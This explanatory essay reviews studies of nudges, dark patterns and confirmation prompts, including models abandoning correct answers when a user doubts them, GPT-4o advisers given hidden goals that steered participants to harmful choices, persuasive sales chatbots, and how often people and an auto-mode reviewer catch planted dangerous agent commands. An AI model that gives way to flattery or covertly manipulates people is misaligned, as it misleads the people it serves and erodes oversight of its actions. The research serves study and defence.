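These questions have no answer key, so nobody can say whether the second answers were better. A model that never changes its answer about whether someone should have children isn't necessarily giving good advice.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions with known answers. After each model's first answer, they tested the replies "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" separately, with no further information. The table shows the number of questions out of 200.

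| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 10 | 9 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 7 | 2 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 6 | 72 | 114 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 12 | 6 | 77 |

The "errors corrected" and "right answers lost" columns show results after the question "Are you sure?". GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after that question, but less than a quarter after the flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7 percent after the question, but 71 percent after the contradiction. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and because these four reacted so differently, the results are a poor guide to how the newer ones behave.

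A repeated answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the model has no new information about the problem and whatever caused a mistake the first time can cause it again. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first answers were right 65.5 percent of the time. If it repeated every wrong answer it didn't correct, about 67 percent of its repeated answers were right, so seeing an answer twice should hardly have raised a user's confidence. That share would be somewhat higher if the model replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones.

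A changed answer is no better evidence, because the model may be responding to the user's doubt rather than to an error. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that models learn to do this when companies train them on human ratings, since people may prefer a model that politely backs down to one that stubbornly defends its answer. In 72 of the 78 cases where GPT-5.2 switched between a right and a wrong answer, it went from right to wrong, so a user who assumed it had caught its own mistake would usually have been misled.

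Models may be more likely to abandon correct answers on the subjects where people most want advice. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible but wrong arguments, and found that the models abandoned them more often on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics. To check whether an answer is right, users need something other than the model's reaction to their doubt, such as a calculation they can redo or a source they can open.

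## Experiments that test whether a design works against the user's own preferences

Researchers can tell whether a prompt or notice misled people on a logic puzzle, because the puzzle has a right answer. But the better of two subscriptions depends on what the customer wants, so many experiments on dark patterns measure only whether a design changes what people choose. If it does, critics often conclude that the design is manipulative.

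Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *The transaction test*, explain that a default can work through inertia and still leave more users with the option that suits them. They imagine an online service that introduces a cheaper plan with less data protection. Suppose 70 of 100 customers would be better off with the cheaper plan, but half of those 70 stay on the old one out of inertia. The company then makes the cheaper plan the default. Only 5 of the 70 now stay on the old plan, but 15 of the 30 who are better off with data protection end up on the new one. The number of customers on the wrong plan has fallen from 35 to 20. But the default works through inertia, as many dark patterns do, and a regulator who looked only at the jump in sign-ups might ban it.

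### The transaction test

To count customers on the wrong plan, Bogliacino and colleagues measure choice inconsistency. Their test has four steps:

1. Find out how much money one feature of a product is worth to the person, or assign the person a value.
2. Offer two versions of the product, one with the feature and one without, at prices that make one version better for that person.
3. Count how many people choose the worse version.
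4. Compare that share between a plain page and the page under suspicion, with people assigned to the pages at random.

Suppose a woman says that data protection is worth €4 to her. She can choose between two entertainment packages, one of which allows her data to be sold to other companies. The researchers price the protected package €1.50 higher, which is €2.50 less than the protection is worth to her. If she picks the cheaper package, she is therefore €2.50 worse off by her own estimate.

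A single choice against a user's own preferences could be a slip, so experiments compare how often people make such choices with and without a dark pattern. If 38 of 100 people make one on a plain page and 47 of 100 do on a page with a dark pattern, the dark pattern caused about nine of the 47 mistakes.

### A confirmation prompt that didn't help

The larger of the two main experiments had 7,430 participants in Bulgaria, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. They stated what data protection was worth to them, then earned €5 if the package they chose matched that value and 50 cents if it didn't. The protected package was the better choice for everyone.

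Bogliacino and colleagues tested three dark patterns that favoured the other package. One hid the line about data protection behind three dots that participants had to click. Another added a blue label that began "Don't waste time looking for what to watch". The third combined this label with a picture matched to the participant's personality, such as a group of friends watching television for an extravert.

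Some participants then saw a confirmation prompt that summarized the package they had selected and asked them to confirm or change their choice. The researchers also varied time pressure. Half the participants earned a little extra for explaining their choice in writing, while the others lost money for every second they took.

| Share choosing the worse package | Asked to explain | Under time pressure |
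|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 38% | 45% |
| Dark pattern | 47% | 51% |
| Dark pattern, then confirmation prompt | 47% | 49% |

Without time pressure, the hidden line raised inconsistent choices by 12 percentage points, the label with a picture by 10 and the label alone by 6. The confirmation prompt did not significantly change any of these effects, whether or not it also told people their data had been used to personalise the offer. The margins of error are consistent with a benefit of a few points, but not with one large enough to cancel the effect of the hidden line.

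Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that haste is probably not why dark patterns work. If it were, they argue, dark patterns should do more harm under time pressure, and a pause to reconsider should help. But they also suggest that time pressure caused mistakes on the page without a dark pattern, among the same people a dark pattern would have misled. If so, the smaller effect of dark patterns under time pressure is weak evidence against haste as the cause.

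The prompt's content may be a better explanation. It showed only the selected package, so someone who had overlooked the difference between the packages had nothing to compare it with. Questions that named the alternative worked better in research by Sharif and her co-authors. A prompt saying "The other package costs €1.50 more and doesn't sell your data" might have worked better here.

Some people may also have made arithmetic errors, which a confirmation prompt doesn't correct. The page gave one package's price for three months and the other's for twelve. Swapping these periods between the packages changed the share of inconsistent choices by about 12 percentage points, as much as the hidden line did.

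### The same design, pointed both ways

In the second experiment, 409 people in Italy acted as buyers. This time the researchers assigned each person a value for data protection and paid them the difference between the chosen package's value and its price. The protected package was again always the better one. On a plain page, 36 percent chose the worse package, compared with 79 percent when the data protection terms were hidden behind three dots.

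Bogliacino and colleagues also tested a persuasive design with a colourful "Selected for you!" tag, a coloured button and one highlighted feature. Inconsistent choices rose by 18 points when the design promoted the worse package and fell by 15 when it promoted the better one. An experiment that measured only changes in behaviour would have made both versions look concerning.

Buyers earned 4.1 points on average with the plain page and almost the same when the design promoted the better package. They earned 3.5 when it promoted the worse package and 2.9 when terms were hidden. Promoting the better package may mainly have prevented mistakes that lost buyers few points, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a gain.

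The design also helped only because the protected package was right for every buyer. If half of the buyers had valued protection at less than its price, the same push would have caused about 18 mistakes per 100 people in that half and prevented 15 per 100 in the other, doing slightly more harm than good. A regulator therefore has to run the test with a realistic mix of preferences.

The influence was equally visible in both versions, so hiddenness can't explain why one hurt people and the other helped. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so they would have to count both versions as manipulative or neither. Bogliacino and colleagues call their test a measure of manipulation, but it is closer to a test of whether people end up better off by their own judgment, which is Thaler and Sunstein's question. Under that test, the friends in the martini story would not count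 as manipulative, even though they secretly steered someone away from drink.

### What the test assumes about preferences

The test assumes that people can price one feature separately from the rest of the product. Someone might value privacy at €4 in general but care much less about who knows which comedies she watches. Nearly a quarter of participants in the six-country experiment chose the top answer, "5 euros or more", so their real valuations could have been much higher than €5.

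The test compares how often people make inconsistent choices on the suspect page and on the plain one. People should misstate their values about as often on both pages, so those mistakes mostly cancel out. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned the values, so participants had none to misstate, yet more than a third chose the worse package on the plain page. This may be partly because the final instruction was to select the package they preferred, with no reminder of how they would be paid.

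A count of inconsistent choices also treats small and large losses alike. In a further experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues had people choose between lotteries. When the lotteries were nearly equal in value to the participant, about 45 percent of choices were inconsistent whatever the design. When the difference was larger, the share was 32 percent with a plain design and 38 percent with dark patterns. Practice also reduced inconsistent choices from 41 to 33 percent with the plain design, but didn't reduce them with dark patterns.

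The assumption that matters most for AI is that the design doesn't change what people want. Bogliacino and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a dark pattern usually gets people past a privacy clause without trying to persuade them that privacy is worthless. A chatbot might try to persuade them, for example by saying that the company removes names from the data. If the woman in the example then decides that protection is worth only €1 to her, choosing the cheaper package contradicts her earlier answer but may be sensible. If what the chatbot said was false, she has been misled. The test would count both cases as the same mistake, so an investigator would also have to check what the chatbot told her.

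### AI advisers with a hidden goal

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI advisers that manipulate in this way on 233 people. Each participant read requests from an imaginary user, rated four possible responses, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated the responses again. Some participants got financial scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker within a budget. One product met the user's needs, while the others were a likely scam, an overpriced model and a cheap device with a costly subscription. Other participants got emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a close friend, where the harmful options included self-blame.

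All the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral adviser had instructions to help the user. A second had a secret goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Result | Neutral | Secret goal | Secret goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
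| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

The paper's abstract puts the rate of harmful financial switches with the neutral adviser at 36 percent instead of 28, which would narrow the gap but leave it large.

These choices were hypothetical, and Sabour and colleagues decided which option was best. For the financial scenarios, this works much like assigning people a value, since the request states a budget and requirements. It is more doubtful for the emotional scenarios, where they chose the response that usually helps people according to psychological studies. That response may not be what a particular person wants or needs.

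Few participants seemed to notice the influence. In the financial scenarios, 87 percent of those with the secretly steered adviser found it helpful, and 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. When the adviser also had a list of tactics, 29 percent mentioned such signs, but participants switched to harmful options about as often as those whose adviser had no list. Noticing may therefore give little protection. The experiment can't show whether the advisers' influence depended on secrecy, because no group was told its adviser's goal.

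A shopping experiment came closer to testing this. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to receive. They had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The share of people who picked a sponsored book depended on how they shopped:

| How people shopped | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
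|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

The labels made no significant difference to what people chose, and concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. People who had seen the warning were still poor at identifying the promoted books, so it didn't make everyone aware of the influence.

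Salvi and colleagues also looked for signs that people had been steered towards books they didn't want. They offered each person a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by 1 point in the search group, so most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. But a transaction test would need to compare the book with the one the person would have picked without the chatbot, and the offer compared it only with a dollar.

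Manipulative language in a conversation doesn't reliably predict how much the conversation influences someone. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with a chatbot, which in some cases had a hidden goal. They then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, and the results didn't correspond to how far people's beliefs had moved. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it influenced people. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate harm in the process, which occurs whenever an AI tries to bypass someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails, from harm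 in the outcome.

### Search results hidden behind a warning

When a nudge aims to improve how people think, it may not be possible to put a price on the better choice. In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) tried another way to distinguish support from manipulation. They applied the nudge to the wrong items and checked whether people still followed it.

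Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In one experiment, participants with firm views on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms saw twelve search results, six on each side. For some participants, results that agreed with them carried a warning about confirmation bias and stayed hidden until they clicked a kind of confirmation prompt, a button acknowledging the risk.

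In the first experiment, with 282 people, 58 percent of clicks on an ordinary results page went to results that agreed with the participant. Hiding those results behind a warning cut the share to 34 percent. But when the warning hid four results chosen at random, people tended to avoid those too, even though the warning was unjustified.

The second experiment, with 307 people, added a group that saw the warning with the result still visible. Results that agreed with the participant received 53 percent of clicks on an ordinary page, 41 percent with the warning alone and 34 percent when the results were also hidden. The warning alone seemed to reduce clicks only on results that agreed with the participant, whereas hiding results reduced clicks on them whether or not they agreed. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, while a warning alone lets them decide.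 The contrast is plausible, but it missed the strict threshold they had set (p = 0.02 against a required 0.005).

This design was open about its purpose, and the warning linked to an encyclopedia article on confirmation bias. Yet 56 percent of people with hidden results never clicked the button to reveal one. Some may have read the warning and taken its advice, while others may have skipped whatever took an extra click. For this second group, the written explanation did not make the influence any less hidden. A definition based on whether influence is hidden therefore has to account for what people took in as well as what was on the screen.

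It is also unclear whether anyone benefited. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what mix of opposing and agreeing articles a person ought to read. The designs did not significantly affect how much participants changed their minds. Participants who opened no articles, whom the researchers excluded from the main analysis, changed their minds about as much as those who opened some.

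### Telling people about the nudge

*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) tested in several settings whether explaining a default weakens it, as it should if nudges work only because people don't notice them. In one, the researchers offered free hot chocolate at a university. A sign said either that the drink came with whipped cream unless the customer declined it, or that it came without cream unless the customer asked for it. With no further explanation, 100 percent took the cream when it was the default and 6 percent when it wasn't. When another sign explained the default and its intended effect, the figures were 90 and 2 percent.

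The same happened when money was involved. Steffel and colleagues offered 429 online workers up to ten extra surveys at two cents each. Workers completed an average of 9.6 surveys when all of them were preselected and 7.0 when they had to tick the ones they wanted. Explaining the default made no significant difference. In other experiments, disclosure did change how fair people thought a default was, so they noticed the explanation and cared about it even though it didn't help them resist the default.

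Steffel and colleagues think this is because people don't know how to counter a default. A default makes people think first of reasons to keep it, and knowing this doesn't bring the reasons against it to mind. Asking people to say why they would prefer one option or the other did weaken the default's effect. A confirmation prompt could do the same by asking for a reason that compares the two plans, though people would have to type an answer each time.

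*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people followed a nudge more often when it came with an explanation. This advantage disappeared in the few studies that also had a group with no nudge, which are the best evidence on how much a nudge changes behaviour. Because 88 percent of the results concern defaults, they provide little evidence about other designs. Only two of the publications report field experiments. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop and the notice about personalised offers in the six-country experiment are among the rarer tests of disclosure with other kinds of influence, and neither significantly affected choices.

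These findings create a practical problem for anyone who relies on the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A company could disclose its default, stop manipulating people by that definition, and still sell them just as many plans they don't want. The findings don't refute the view, because it concerns what makes an influence wrong, and an influence can be hidden even if hiding it isn't what makes it work.

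### Who is moved most

A nudge's average effect can hide large differences between people. In the six studies in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) found that nudges influenced people more if they had lower socioeconomic status, less knowledge of the subject or weaker number skills. They tested defaults, the order of options and the number of options, in decisions ranging from credit cards to health during the COVID-19 pandemic. One study used reports from people whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a retirement plan.

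A nudge can narrow or widen the gap between groups' choices, depending on which option it favors. Suppose a preselected credit card sways 30 of 100 people who struggle with percentages and 10 of 100 who don't. The gap shrinks by 20 points if the preselected card is the best one and grows by 20 if it is the worst. Mrkva and colleagues found that good nudges narrowed disparities compared with bad ones.

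They suggest that people who are unsure about a subject often form their preferences on the spot and accept the default to avoid an uncomfortable decision. This complicates the transaction test, because someone with no settled idea of what data protection is worth may be guessing when she gives a figure, and a choice that contradicts a guess may not be much of a mistake. The preferences of the people whom nudges influence most may be the hardest to measure.

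It may also explain why dark patterns were no more harmful under time pressure in the six-country experiment. Bogliacino and colleagues used time pressure as a proxy for vulnerability, but a person in a hurry may still know how subscriptions work. Among people with the AI advisers, lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful financial switches, while the links with unemployment and trust in AI could be due to chance.

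What users know also affects whether a design's purpose is hidden from them. Someone who knows that card companies profit from unpaid balances can guess why a page highlights the low minimum payment, but the same page may look like friendly advice to someone who doesn't.

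## Field experiments on apps and websites

On a live app, researchers can show a prompt to a random half of the users, who are writing to real people or spending their own money, and count what both halves do over several weeks. They can't plant errors or assign people a value for data protection. Companies have run such experiments on two kinds of confirmation prompt. Social apps ask people to reconsider a message that a model has classified as offensive, and shops ask buyers to confirm their choice or switch.

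### Twitter's prompt

The largest published test of a "reconsider" prompt ran on Twitter for six weeks in early 2021. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes the design, which is close to Sunstein's Civility Check. When someone tried to post a reply in English to another user, a language model scored the text for threats, harassment and personal attacks. If the score was high enough, Twitter showed the writer the reply again, asked whether they wanted to review it, and offered buttons to send, edit or delete it. The first time people wrote such a reply, Twitter randomly assigned them to a group that got the prompt or a group that never did. The trial enrolled 219,052 people, and nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

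Outside readers found few false alarms. Before the trial, panels of five people read 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt and judged 95 percent of them toxic by majority vote. Writers who saw the prompt may have disagreed, since most of them sent their replies anyway.

| What the writer did | Per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 690 |
| Deleted it | 90 |
| Edited it to be less offensive | about 81 |
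| Edited it, but left it just as offensive | about 132 |
| Edited it to be more offensive | about 7 |

The last three rows are estimates, because Katsaros and colleagues compared the before and after versions of only 100 edited replies. Many of the edits that made no difference just put asterisks into a swear word or changed something unrelated to the insult. Counting every edit as a sign that the user had reconsidered would therefore have made the prompt look about twice as effective as it was.

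Over the whole trial, people in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4 percent fewer than the average of 6.20 in the other group. The total number of replies hardly changed, so the prompt didn't drive people out of conversations.

The fall is small partly because most offensive replies never met the conditions for a prompt. The published totals imply that only about 2 of the 6.2 offensive replies per person did, perhaps because the limit of two prompts a day left further replies by the most prolific writers unprompted. After about 16 percent of prompts, the writer deleted the reply or edited it into something that outside raters no longer called toxic. The same totals suggest that, at just under two prompts per person, these deletions and edits account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.4 offensive replies per person that disappeared.

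The rest probably came from a change in what people wrote later. Compared with the other group, 4.3 percent fewer people in the prompted group went on to draft a second reply that met the conditions, and 12.9 percent fewer drafted a fifth. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 20 percent, which doesn't match its table.) Katsaros and colleagues think the prompt made people more aware of how they wrote. But the model that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies, so the count would also have fallen if people had merely learned to word offensive replies in ways the model missed. Human raters checked a sample of the edited replies, but not the ones people wrote later.

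The prompt became less effective with repeated use. People deleted 11 percent of the replies that triggered their first prompt, and a smaller share each time after that. Those who went on to trigger five or more prompts responded to the first one about as well as everyone else, so the prompt could influence even habitual offenders. Because 63 percent of people drafted only one qualifying reply, the trial offers little evidence about how someone would react to a fiftieth prompt. Twitter also left the prompt on throughout, so the trial can't show whether it worked as a boost, with an effect that would last after the prompt was removed.

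Other users seemed to benefit slightly. Of the answers to replies from people who were prompted, 2.9 percent were offensive, compared with 3.1 percent in the other group. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that people imitate hostility, but part of the difference may arise because the worst replies were deleted and so got no answers.

Later trials on Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, don't support a broader version of the imitation idea. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report that hiding offensive content from 50,000 people cut their views of offensive posts by 95 percent, but that these people didn't write significantly less offensive content than 50,000 others. Such content may be too scarce on Nextdoor to settle the matter. In an earlier Nextdoor trial with a weaker filter, about one comment per 80 members per month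 was reported as hurtful. At that rate, a fall as small as Twitter's would have been far too small for the trial to detect reliably. Being insulted directly is also a stronger provocation than reading a neighbour's rude post.

There is less evidence that the prompts helped the people who saw them. Katsaros and colleagues expected prompted people to delete fewer tweets because they would have less to regret, but deletions didn't change. Deletions are a crude measure of regret, since people deleted about 18 tweets each and only about two of their replies had triggered a prompt, but the trial had no better one. Nobody asked people how they felt about the prompt, and someone answering an insult might well have resented it.

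The researchers also tested only one version of the prompt, which interrupted people, hinted that their words were offensive and perhaps made them worry that Twitter was watching. A second version that asked everyone to review a random reply would have helped to separate the effect of the pause from that of the hint. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company paid for the study, though they published the number of people who ignored the prompt, which makes the results easier to trust.

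### Tinder's "Are You Sure?"

Six weeks after Twitter's trial ended, the dating app Tinder (2021) announced a similar prompt for private messages. The company had trained the model behind it on messages that members had reported. According to the announcement, the prompt reduced inappropriate language by more than 10 percent in early testing, and people who saw it were less likely to be reported over the next month. Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* repeated both results and noted the resemblance to Twitter's prompt.

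Tinder's 10 percent can't be compared with Twitter's 6.4 percent, because Tinder's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the length of the test, mention a control group, or define inappropriate language. If Tinder used its detector to measure inappropriate language, its result has the same weakness as Twitter's, without any human check on the edits.

How much the claim about later reports shows depends on what Tinder compared the prompted members with. If it compared them with their own past, some improvement was likely anyway, because people tend to trigger a prompt when they are behaving worse than usual. If it compared them with members who had never triggered one, a lower rate of reports would be remarkable, since the prompted group had by definition sent or nearly sent worse messages. A random control group would have removed the problem. Tinder was also encouraging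 recipients to complain through a feature called "Does This Bother You?", which it said had raised reports of inappropriate messages by 46 percent, so the number of reports could change even if members' behavior did not.

Grüning and Katsaros observe that most public evidence on features like Tinder's prompt comes from corporate blog posts and press interviews with few experimental details. Companies have little reason to announce prompts that failed, so the announcements together would overstate how well these prompts work even if each one were true. Tinder's prompt may still work as well as the company said.

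### Later trials on Reddit and Wikipedia

In some later trials, other people judged the result. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested a Reddit feature that checks posts as people draft them. Volunteer moderators write the rules, which match patterns in the text. For example, every title in the question-and-answer community AskReddit has to end with a question mark. Some rules only show a message, while others also block the post until it complies, which makes them stronger than a nudge.

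The trial covered 97,616 people in 33 communities. People with the feature submitted 13 percent fewer posts than those without it, but 5.8 percent more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. They also started fewer drafts, perhaps because people who fix a post before submitting it don't have to start again after a removal. Readers reported their posts 9 percent less often and gave them more comments and upvotes.

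Automatic removals fell by 35 percent, but some of this drop may come from rules catching faults in drafts that they used to catch in finished posts. Removals by human moderators didn't change significantly. The rise in surviving posts is better evidence that users benefited, since they presumably wanted their posts to stay up. However, the communities had volunteered for the trial, and the gains were largest in those that wrote many rules. The messages could also be specific about the fault, which is much easier when a post lacks a question mark than when it contains a cruel joke.

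One Wikipedia prompt asks people who add text without a source to supply one before publishing. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* found that, with the prompt, people were 2.2 times as likely to publish new text that had a source and remained in the article for 48 hours. Much of that increase is expected, because the prompt asks for a source. The share of additions that other editors undid also fell by 8.6 percent, which is a better sign of quality.

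Biased or promotional language is the harder fault. In September 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit organisation behind Wikipedia, began testing Tone Check in French, Japanese and Portuguese. Tone Check uses a model to detect such language in newcomers' edits and prompts them to revise it. The foundation's plan, *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, set rules in advance for pausing the prompt's expansion. The foundation would pause if the share of people finishing their edits fell by 20 percent or more. It would also pause if more edits were free of biased language but other editors undid more of them. This second rule guards against the weakness in Twitter's trial, where writers could revise their text enough to pass the model's check but still not satisfy other people. The foundation has since turned Tone Check on by default at its partner wikis.

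The plan also reports that, in early results, editors undid 24.7 percent of edits that had triggered several prompts and 13.8 percent of those that had triggered one. Repeated prompts might have annoyed people into writing worse text, but more likely, worse text triggered more prompts. Only the comparison with a random control group can distinguish these explanations.

### Confirm or switch

Kellen Mrkva, Shannon Duncan, Marissa Sharif and Stanley Zuo tested the confirmation nudge in two businesses and in the laboratory. Their paper, *Confirmation Choice Architecture*, appeared online in 2025 and in the October 2026 issue of the *Journal of Consumer Research*, according to Nordqvist's *Confirmation prompts can change subscription choices, but add checkout friction* (2026).

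In the laboratory, asking people to confirm their plan or switch to the yearly one raised the share choosing the yearly plan from about a third to nearly half. Knowledge at Wharton compares this to what companies achieve by preselecting the yearly plan. When only people who had first picked the monthly plan could switch, between a fifth and a quarter of them did. The researchers had registered these tests in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

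The effect also appeared among paying customers. A children's learning app randomly assigned users to the normal sign-up process or to one with the extra question. The question raised the share choosing the yearly plan by more than 8 percentage points. At a jewellery shop, asking customers to confirm or rethink their purchase raised the share who added a service plan from about 19 percent to nearly 32 percent.

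With the extra question, the jeweller's revenue nevertheless fell by $0.64 per visitor, and slightly more shoppers left without buying anything. Suppose that in a hypothetical shop without the question, 30 of 1,000 visitors buy a $500 ring, and 19 percent of those buyers add a $60 service plan. With the question, only 28 buy the ring, but 32 percent of them add the plan. The shop sells about three more plans, worth roughly $200, but loses two ring sales worth $1,000. Revenue per visitor also varies a good deal by chance when few visitors buy and some spend a lot, so the jeweller's real loss could be larger or smaller than $0.64.

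At the learning app, the extra revenue from yearly customers exceeded the revenue lost from people who dropped out. Sellers who looked only at the share choosing the more expensive option would have considered both tests successful.

The wording also mattered. More customers upgraded when asked whether they wanted to upgrade than when asked whether they wanted to proceed without upgrading. Attention to the alternative may not be the only reason, because both questions mention upgrading but "yes" has opposite meanings. Someone who tends to click "yes" to get through a checkout would upgrade under the first wording and keep the basic plan under the second. A researcher could separate the two explanations by labeling the buttons with the plan names instead of "yes" and "no".

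The effect was stronger when customers stood to gain financially and largely disappeared when the alternative was clearly inferior. This is the best evidence that people were thinking about the offer. Sharif recommends using these prompts only where the alternative benefits the customer.

Nearly 2,000 people also gave their opinion of confirmation nudges. They were more likely to call the nudges helpful than harmful, but according to Nordqvist they also saw them as more manipulative than other conditions. The prompts left people's overall experience about the same and made them feel slightly worse about the company. These answers are compatible, since a customer can be glad to hear about a discount and still notice that the shop asked for its own reasons. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, noticing this would count against calling the prompt manipulative, so the people surveyed probably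 meant something closer to pressure.

### Who gains

Both kinds of prompt push users in only one direction. Twitter never asked polite writers to be blunter, and the learning app had no reason to talk yearly customers into the monthly plan. But the prompts differ in who benefits. A softened reply mainly helps its recipient, along with a platform that wants pleasant conversations. A switch to the yearly plan mainly helps the seller, and it helps the customer only if she keeps using the product long enough.

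Many customers may not use the app for a full year. Its yearly customers brought in more than twice as much revenue over time as the others. At hypothetical prices of $10 a month and $96 a year, that would mean the average monthly customer paid less than $48 and left within five months. A customer who switched to the yearly plan because of the prompt might pay double for an app she would otherwise have dropped. She might also use it for longer because she had paid for it, and people who choose a yearly plan may like the app more to begin with. Revenue alone doesn't show whether a customer's child practised all year or the customer forgot about the app after a few months.

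There is some reason to expect the second case. In *Nudges Increase Choosing but Decrease Consuming*, Polman and Maglio (2024) followed people for months after a nudge had influenced what they chose. People nudged toward a houseplant got rid of it 16 percent sooner than the control group did, according to the University of Toronto's *'Nudging' consumers is a common marketing tactic*. These nudges were defaults and decoys, not confirmation prompts, and the result concerns houseplants rather than subscriptions. Still, the company behind the learning app could have checked for the same pattern by counting how many lessons each group's children completed. It could also have looked at customers who know little about prices, since Mrkva and colleagues found that other nudges influence them most.

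Each trial measured most carefully what the company wanted to change. Twitter counted offensive replies, and the sellers counted plans and revenue. The Reddit and Wikipedia measures were closer to what the prompted users wanted, because people who write a post or an addition usually hope it won't be removed. None of these measures shows whether people were glad to be asked. A seller could find out by asking customers, including those who never saw the prompt, which plan they would pick again six months later. Twitter could have asked writers the next morning whether they wanted to keep the prompt on.

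Customers can object to an unwelcome question by leaving, and the jeweller lost sales when they did. Sharif suggests asking after the purchase instead, and Knowledge at Wharton mentions early evidence that this can raise revenue without increasing cancellations, though it needs more testing. Asking later avoids the risk that customers lose patience halfway through a purchase, but it also removes the seller's clearest sign that the question bothered them. The seller would have to look for signs in refunds, complaints and renewals a year later.

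## Approving an AI agent's actions: usage records and experiments

People in Twitter's trial saw just under two prompts each in six weeks. Programmers who work with an AI agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, and they approve nearly all of them. In early 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, according to Anthropic, the rate was 97 percent. Yet users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them.

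A user who approves 97 percent of an agent's requests may be careful or careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them unwanted. A user who reads every request and refuses only those 30 has a 97 percent approval rate. Now suppose that only one request is dangerous. A user who approves it without looking, and refuses only 30 harmless requests because she would rather do the job differently, has the same approval rate. To tell these users apart, a researcher has to know which requests were bad, which a count of approvals doesn't show.

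The rejected plans at least show that users are willing to say no to Claude Code. But a plan involves many choices on which sensible people differ, and someone may reject it just to change one step, whereas a request to run the tests leaves little to object to. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent got better at proposing what they want.

The approval rate also excludes actions that triggered no prompt. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands or used the mode that skips prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. As of June 2026, about half of active users had written a standing permission for typed commands, and many of these were broad enough to cover almost anything. People who find prompts tiresome are the most likely to switch them off, so those who still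 answer them may be the more careful users.

### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked.

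143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937, or 89 percent, of the same commands.

Testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused only 6 of those it allowed. That leaves 110 commands that got past both. If the testers had reviewed only what auto mode let through, and had given the same answers, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A human reviewer helps most by catching what the software misses, which seldom happened here. Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5 percent of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

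The decline over a session fits what psychologists know about habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the vendor randomized how many prompts came before that command, the testers who had already answered 50 may have been the ones who click fastest.

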